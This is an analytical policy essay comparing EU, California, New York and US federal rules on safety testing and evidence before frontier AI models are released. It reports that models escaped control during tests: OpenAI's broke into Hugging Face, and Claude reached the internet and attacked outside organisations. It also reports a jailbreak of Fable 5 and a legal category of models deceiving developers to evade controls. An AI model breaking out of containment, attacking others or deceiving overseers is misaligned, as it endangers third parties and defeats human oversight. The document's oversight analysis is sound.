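The developer now compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, which has to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose it has decided that a model that succeeds at half of a set of hacking tasks needs stronger protection, and its model succeeds at 42%. The developer can proceed with a margin of five percentage points, but not with a margin of ten. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, so the developer chooses the margin too.

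If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold the model or restrict its release, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment. If it finds the risk acceptable, it can release the model without waiting for a reply from the AI Office, which issues no approval or licence.

The developer does have to put its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. The parts that bear most on malicious use are:

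- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company made the decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it
- all evaluation results needed to understand the risk, with the methods of elicitation and scoring
- a comparison of the risk with the safeguards in place and with the model's full ability drawn out
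- every safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from the outside evaluators

The second item is probably the most valuable. A developer might write that its justification fails if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most biology questions and the company cannot fix it within a week. Anyone at the AI Office can check whether that has happened, and if it has, the developer must update the Report. A vague condition such as "a major change in the threat landscape" would commit the developer to very little, so the AI Office should look closely at how precisely these conditions are worded.

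The random samples let the AI Office see what the model actually did instead of relying on the developer's summary. But if 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeed, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including a success, and it would take about 300 to reach a 95% chance. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and the developer must include any individual test run that materially affects one's understanding of the risk. A successful jailbreak for a pathogen would surely count. As written, this improves on AI 800-1, whose list of red-teaming records did not include the attacks that worked.

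The AI Office gets the Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, so an American developer might have to leave out test results that its own government has classified. Signatories publish a summary for the public only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards if disclosed.

The Model Report's greatest weakness as a check before release is its timing. The developer has to finish it before release, but need only give the AI Office access "by the time" the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can hand in the full Report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, with the justification for release and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results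 can follow later, so in our example the AI Office might first see them on 28 June, three weeks after the public got the model.

The developer must then update the Report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines the justification. If the developer itself makes a major change, such as giving the model new tools, it must redo the assessment before releasing the change. It must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

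### The lighter route

The Code relaxes some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer model", so that developers need not assess every smaller or cheaper version of an existing model from scratch. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time, and must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, such as in their safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

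If the new model meets these conditions, the developer needs no outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer must still file a Model Report that gives its grounds for the comparison.

A reference model qualifies if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has received its Report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify without that assessment, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This rule is generous, because a year or more of public use is some evidence that a model does not enable common harms but poor evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

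Capabilities could also drift upward gradually. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and a model that has been compared in this way could later serve as a reference for the next one, if it has completed the full process. Ten such increases could add up to a large one. The developer is supposed to include a wide enough margin for uncertainty. A reviewer who looked at the whole series would notice the trend, but might miss it by looking only at the latest comparison.

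### Signatories and refusers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. xAI said the same month that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

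A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It would still need evidence of adversarial testing and of how it reduced the risks, but it would not have to use the Code's tiers or file a Model Report. It would also have less certainty that the Commission will accept its evidence. The Commission says signatories benefit from "increased trust".

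The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Once a European harmonised standard on these duties exists, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with them, to the extent that the standard covers them.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It also promised not to reproach signatories that had not yet implemented every measure, provided they acted in good faith. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

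Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information.

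*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate models. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers would let the AI Office repeat a developer's red-teaming under better conditions than most outside testers get.

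The same regulation contains the closest thing in EU law to a veto over a release. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds on first examination that a company has broken the Act. To use this power before a release, it would need to know about the danger beforehand. The Model Report may arrive only on the day of release, so earlier information would have to come from the notification, the Framework or the Commission's regular talks with the company.

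The AI Office prefers to work through those talks. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases in which they are not enough. That may be sensible while there is no agreement on what counts as good evidence. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a private dialogue has led a company to fix a weak safeguard or only to explain it better.

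How well these filings are checked depends a good deal on who reads them. In their 2025 statement, the drafting chairs praised the AI Office's staff but thought there were far too few of them. They wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, and they urged the Commission to offer higher pay and hire much faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. They also worried that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for enforcement. An office with these gaps could confirm that a Model Report is complete and still miss a badly designed test.

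The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. The amendment also widened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems built on such models, where the same corporate group develops both the model and the system. Under one of the regulation's recitals, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, but the amounts are left to the EU's budget process.

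### The first investigations

The first major test of the new powers concerns models that escaped their developers' control during testing, which is not strictly malicious use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the first intrusion was "silence".

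By October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. External evaluation and monitoring also matter for malicious use.

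On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

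Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Act's wording gives them some support, since its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On that reading, Article 55 does not yet apply to an unreleased model in a laboratory.

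The Commission, for its part, can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would be odd if the duty covered only what happens after release. Signatories to the Code also promise to assess risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. One way to reconcile the texts is that the duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market but then also covers how it built and tested the model. On that reading, a model that never reaches the market would be exempt, however dangerous its tests were. The exemption would be harder to claim if the models in the two incidents were already on sale in some form.

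The dispute matters for evidence about malicious use because developers produce most of it before release. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may be unable to compel a company to hand over red-team results until the model launches. The Commission's new power to keep a model off the market is hard to reconcile with that narrow view, though the power may prove useful mainly against models already on sale.

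## What do California and New York require?

Congress has passed no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the binding US duties to publish evidence before release come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to state how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and then to follow what they stated. Neither law sets a minimum level of resistance to misuse.

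### What a developer must publish in California

California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning or other major changes the developer makes later. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

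Outsiders can't easily tell which models the threshold covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies that California and EU rules govern. Three is probably too low a count, because developers rarely publish their training totals.

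A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The most important for malicious use are the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before deciding to release, and how it uses outsiders to check the risks and safeguards. The duty to comply gives the law its force. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish much the same thing, but they could not be fined for failing to follow it.

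The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators. A system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains this information.

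These summaries can be short. A developer assessing whether its model could help a novice produce a pathogen might report that it tested the model on biology tasks, that the results fell below its threshold and that one outside firm took part. The EU's Model Report must contain far more detail. A developer in California may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years, but SB 53 does not require the developer to send it to the state.

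### Which risks count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or escaping the control of its developer or user.

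Under the wording on cyber-attacks, an attack on a hospital's network could count if a gang left a model to carry it out unsupervised. It seems not to count if the gang's members directed the model at every step, even if they could never have broken in without it. Much malicious use of AI in hacking is directed by people in this way, and a developer's framework could ignore it without breaking the law.

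For biology, the definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. But the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that last year's models give the same answers. This partly solves the problem of the rising baseline. Lawyers could still argue over whether a clear protocol is "substantially similar" to the same facts scattered across forty papers.

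### New York's version

New York's legislature initially passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if the developer determined that it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

New York later removed that ban on releasing a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.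 The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendment, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53.

Hochul's objection was valid, since "unreasonable risk" means little until somebody decides how much risk is reasonable. The legislature removed the duty, though it could have answered the objection by making the duty more specific, for instance by stating which tests a developer had to run.

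The definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk are now the same in both states. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Required by release | Transparency report | Transparency report and a current disclosure statement |
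| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act |

A large developer may not deploy a model in New York without a disclosure statement. The statement is like a licence in that respect, but it only has to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company of this size.

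New York's more promising addition is to let a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules requiring further reports or publications, including copies of the frameworks. The office could probably use this power to get much fuller evidence than California does. It is less clear that a power over "reporting or publication requirements" lets the office decide how robust a safeguard has to be.

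Illinois has since enacted a similar law, S.B. 315. CSIS reports that it requires third-party evaluation, which neither California nor New York does. A bill in Michigan would require it too, while one in Massachusetts would only require developers to disclose whether they used third-party evaluators. Compulsory evaluation could mean checking whether a company followed its own framework or testing the model itself, but only testing the model can show whether the framework is adequate.

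### A weak framework, faithfully followed

A hypothetical developer has $5 billion in annual revenue. Its framework classes a model as dangerous in biology only if three-quarters of novices who use it can complete every laboratory step towards producing a virus. The developer will add filters to a model that reaches that threshold, and will consider them adequate if two employees fail to get past them in an afternoon. It runs its tests honestly, finds that 40% of novices succeed, releases the model without filters, and publishes an accurate summary.

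California's Attorney General, the only person who can sue for penalties under SB 53, would struggle to find a violation, even though most specialists would be alarmed by 40%. The developer published a framework that covers the ten topics, followed it, and reported the result. It made no false statement unless it also claimed that the model was safe, and even then the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General could argue that such a weak document is not a "compliant" framework, but the statute only requires the document to describe the company's approach, which it does.

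New York's Attorney General would have much the same difficulty. The state office could demand more information, but the developer could provide it and keep selling the model.

A competitor might commit in its framework to a month of external red-teaming before every release, then launch after three weeks while the testers are still finding jailbreaks. It would have broken the law, even though it tested its safeguards far more seriously than the first company did. A sensible lawyer would advise both companies to make weaker or vaguer commitments next time.

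The first developer would still face some consequences. Journalists, customers and competitors could read the framework, and the 40% figure would probably cause an outcry. If the company had signed the EU Code, it would have to justify its threshold to the AI Office. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so victims could sue for negligence and cite the framework as evidence, but only after someone had used the model to make a weapon and harmed them.

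A developer can also lower its standards when a test goes badly. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification for the change. It could therefore raise its threshold and release the model two days later, while the old framework is still on its website. The Attorney General might call that misleading, but if the developer publishes the new version immediately, embarrassment is the main thing discouraging the change.

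The fines are also small. A penalty of $1 million is 0.02% of the imaginary developer's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $150 million. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report, but the statute sets no fine if it doesn't.

### The stricter law that California rejected

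SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The Attorney General could have argued that releasing the 40% model was illegal, even if the company's own documents permitted it. A court would then have had to decide how much help to a novice is unreasonable, with little agreed science to guide it.

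The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the most controversial provisions and says that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome. Industry lobbied hard against the bill, partly because of how it would affect open-weight models.

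Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of a threshold based on computing power, but it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and an added revenue test. The more important difference between the two bills is what they require of the companies they cover.

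Legislators made SB 53 milder still before passing it. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a serious case for starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislator who set a pass mark in 2024 would have had to choose a test, and many tests from that year are now useless. The argument works only if developers publish enough detail for regulators to learn from, and a one-paragraph summary might not provide it.

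### The first year in California

Before SB 53, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS. The law at least makes it illegal for the companies it covers to say nothing on the subject. The state has not yet published figures on the law's first year. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the incident reports it receives, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers.

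Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Bauer-Kahan has a reason to stress SB 53's gaps because she is promoting a bill to strengthen it, but the statute's wording supports her complaint. Most of its categories of reportable incidents require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

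The gap in SB 53's reporting rules is worse for malicious use. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons. A failed attempt is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. If someone got past a model's filters, obtained a usable protocol and was arrested before using it, the developer would not have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, even though few events would give a regulator better evidence of whether the safeguards work.

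In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a first step. As they describe it, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports to deal with first.

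Although SB 53 is meant to let California "trust but verify," it gives the Office of Emergency Services reports without the right to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary. Whistleblowers may be the best check the law provides, since employees who manage these risks can tell the Attorney General about a serious danger or a violation without fear of legal retaliation.

California is now trying to add the missing verification. In September Newsom signed two laws, one to certify independent organisations that can assess models and one to register AI auditors. The executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the independent organisations. It also asks for advice on placing evaluators inside laboratories, having them verify companies' frameworks and reports, and requiring a "kill switch". LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety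 plans* (2026) notes that this revives parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature agreed, the developer with the 40% threshold could no longer choose it alone, and the state would have to set a better one.

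On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to put much of this into law. It would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before releasing a model or using it internally, and would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest companies. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, and developers would have 24 hours to report a wider range of incidents. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the bill by a supporter, reports that AB 1 would also lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and that the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

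### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since 2025. That year Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them and dropped it. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them, as CSIS recounts. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike these laws down or Congress to override them.

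Congress's latest attempt to limit state AI laws is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it, and the next Congress begins on 3 January. Newsweek says the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and control. It might also override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though the states could argue that a duty to publish a report at release regulates deployment, not development.

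SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of the state's if the federal system is at least as strict. Newsom wants Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. SB 53 remains in force for now, and New York's law is due to take effect two days before the new Congress meets.

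## How does the US federal government test models before release?

The federal government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with five companies and, since June 2026, under a second voluntary scheme set up by executive order. No federal law requires a developer to let the government test a model before release. Also in June 2026, the government used export-control law to take two released models offline. Critics on the left and right have argued since then that companies can no longer safely refuse testing.

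### The Commerce Department's agreements

The Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

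The agreements stayed in place after the change, though CAISI says it has renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

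Developers may give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI can examine models before and after release, so in principle it could also test the version that customers use, with its safeguards in place.

CAISI has no say over a model's release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for making the results public. Meta was not among the five companies that had signed by May 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that CAISI's responsibilities are not set out in law, so an administration can change them on its own.

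The center's leadership has been unsettled too. In April 2026 the administration changed its mind about putting a former Anthropic researcher in charge. By May the center had a new director, Chris Fall, but in November it had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House responded with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of the order is about defending computer networks and finding software flaws before criminals do. Section 3 covers testing before release.

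A developer might plan to give a new model to twenty banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

The government first needs a benchmark, so the order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". There are reasonable grounds for secrecy, since a published test would reveal to attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But outsiders cannot check whether a classified test measures the right thing.

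The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, then consults other officials and decides whether the model is covered. A developer can ask the government about a model it is still building. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that a developer may otherwise not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. The firm also considers it significant that the order gives this job to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, but a European or Asian developer might hesitate to give it an unreleased model.

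If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". In our example, access could begin on 30 January. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Thirty days include about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code. The government would have time for one round of tests, but little time to retest the model after the developer fixed a problem.

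The 30 days count back from 1 March, when the banks and utilities get the model, not from the public launch. The order sets no minimum period between partner access and public launch. A developer that skipped the partner stage would have no obvious date to count from.

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, whose early access is meant to give defenders a head start. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might use covered models to protect themselves. But it contains no criteria for choosing partners, and Ropes & Gray warns that the choice could affect competition. For example, a security company that got the model in March could offer its customers things that a rival could not offer until April.

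Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without some basis in a statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the clause as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", but finds that the rest of the section creates the government test a mandatory system would need to determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

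The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

### A test of ability in one field

A model is a covered frontier model if it is good at hacking, whether or not its safeguards stop people from using it that way. Section 3 does not require developers to show that their safeguards work. Biden's 2023 order did require developers to report their red-team results.

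The benchmark also covers only cyber-attacks. A model that could help a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen would fall outside the scheme if it were mediocre at hacking. The government would have to rely on CAISI for such a model, since CAISI's agreements are not limited to cyber-attacks.

Agencies with a month's access could test the safeguards too, and the Congressional Research Service thinks participants may face probing questions about their red-teaming. But the order doesn't specify what should happen if a model's filters are weak. The government had to decide that for one model ten days after Trump signed the order.

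### How Fable 5 went offline

Claude Fable 5 is the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

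Both sides accepted that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. Giving the government's account, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

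Anthropic was arguing about marginal risk, while Sacks was talking about how bad the jailbreak itself was, so both could be right. A published standard would have had to specify which of the two counts and how to measure it. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and it has proposed one so that companies and governments can at least discuss the same thing.

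The government did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. The rules fit a model's weights fairly well, but people who use a hosted model never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that answering a foreigner's questions counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also calls the regulations "a strained fit" and notes that the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

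The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. That work may have included useful engineering on the filters, but "alignment" with US interests is not a standard the next developer can test a model against.

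### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

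The government's request therefore delayed the public launch by about two weeks. The agencies had not yet written the framework for such reviews, which was due by 1 August. Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A finished framework that nobody can read

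On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House would not release it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the three leading developers know roughly what the government wants, while a smaller competitor may not.

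An official confirmed to CBS News that the Trump administration had finalized its framework for testing AI models, but did not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Five weeks later, the White House still had not published the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages. They named two officials who had taken part in the discussions, but the government had blacked out nearly everything else of interest, Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Later that month the two sides reached an agreement. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it would not produce key documents,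 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a good case for keeping a hacking benchmark secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the review procedure. Knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can contest the decision would not help an attacker. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists details that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

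### Fewer published results

In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had also told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. According to Gizmodo, the *Journal*'s sources said some officials thought the executive order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

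Some of the president's fellow Republicans criticized the policy. Senator Ted Budd argued in his June *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more research by the center would make American AI more competitive.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the version in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). NIST, the center's parent body, still publishes guidance on how to test models, but this can't replace published test results. If a developer reports that its model is poor at hacking and CAISSI has found otherwise, the public may never learn of the disagreement.

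### Britain's place in the queue

In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute before release. The White House wanted an American review first "because they're American companies", according to a quote in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). According to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models.

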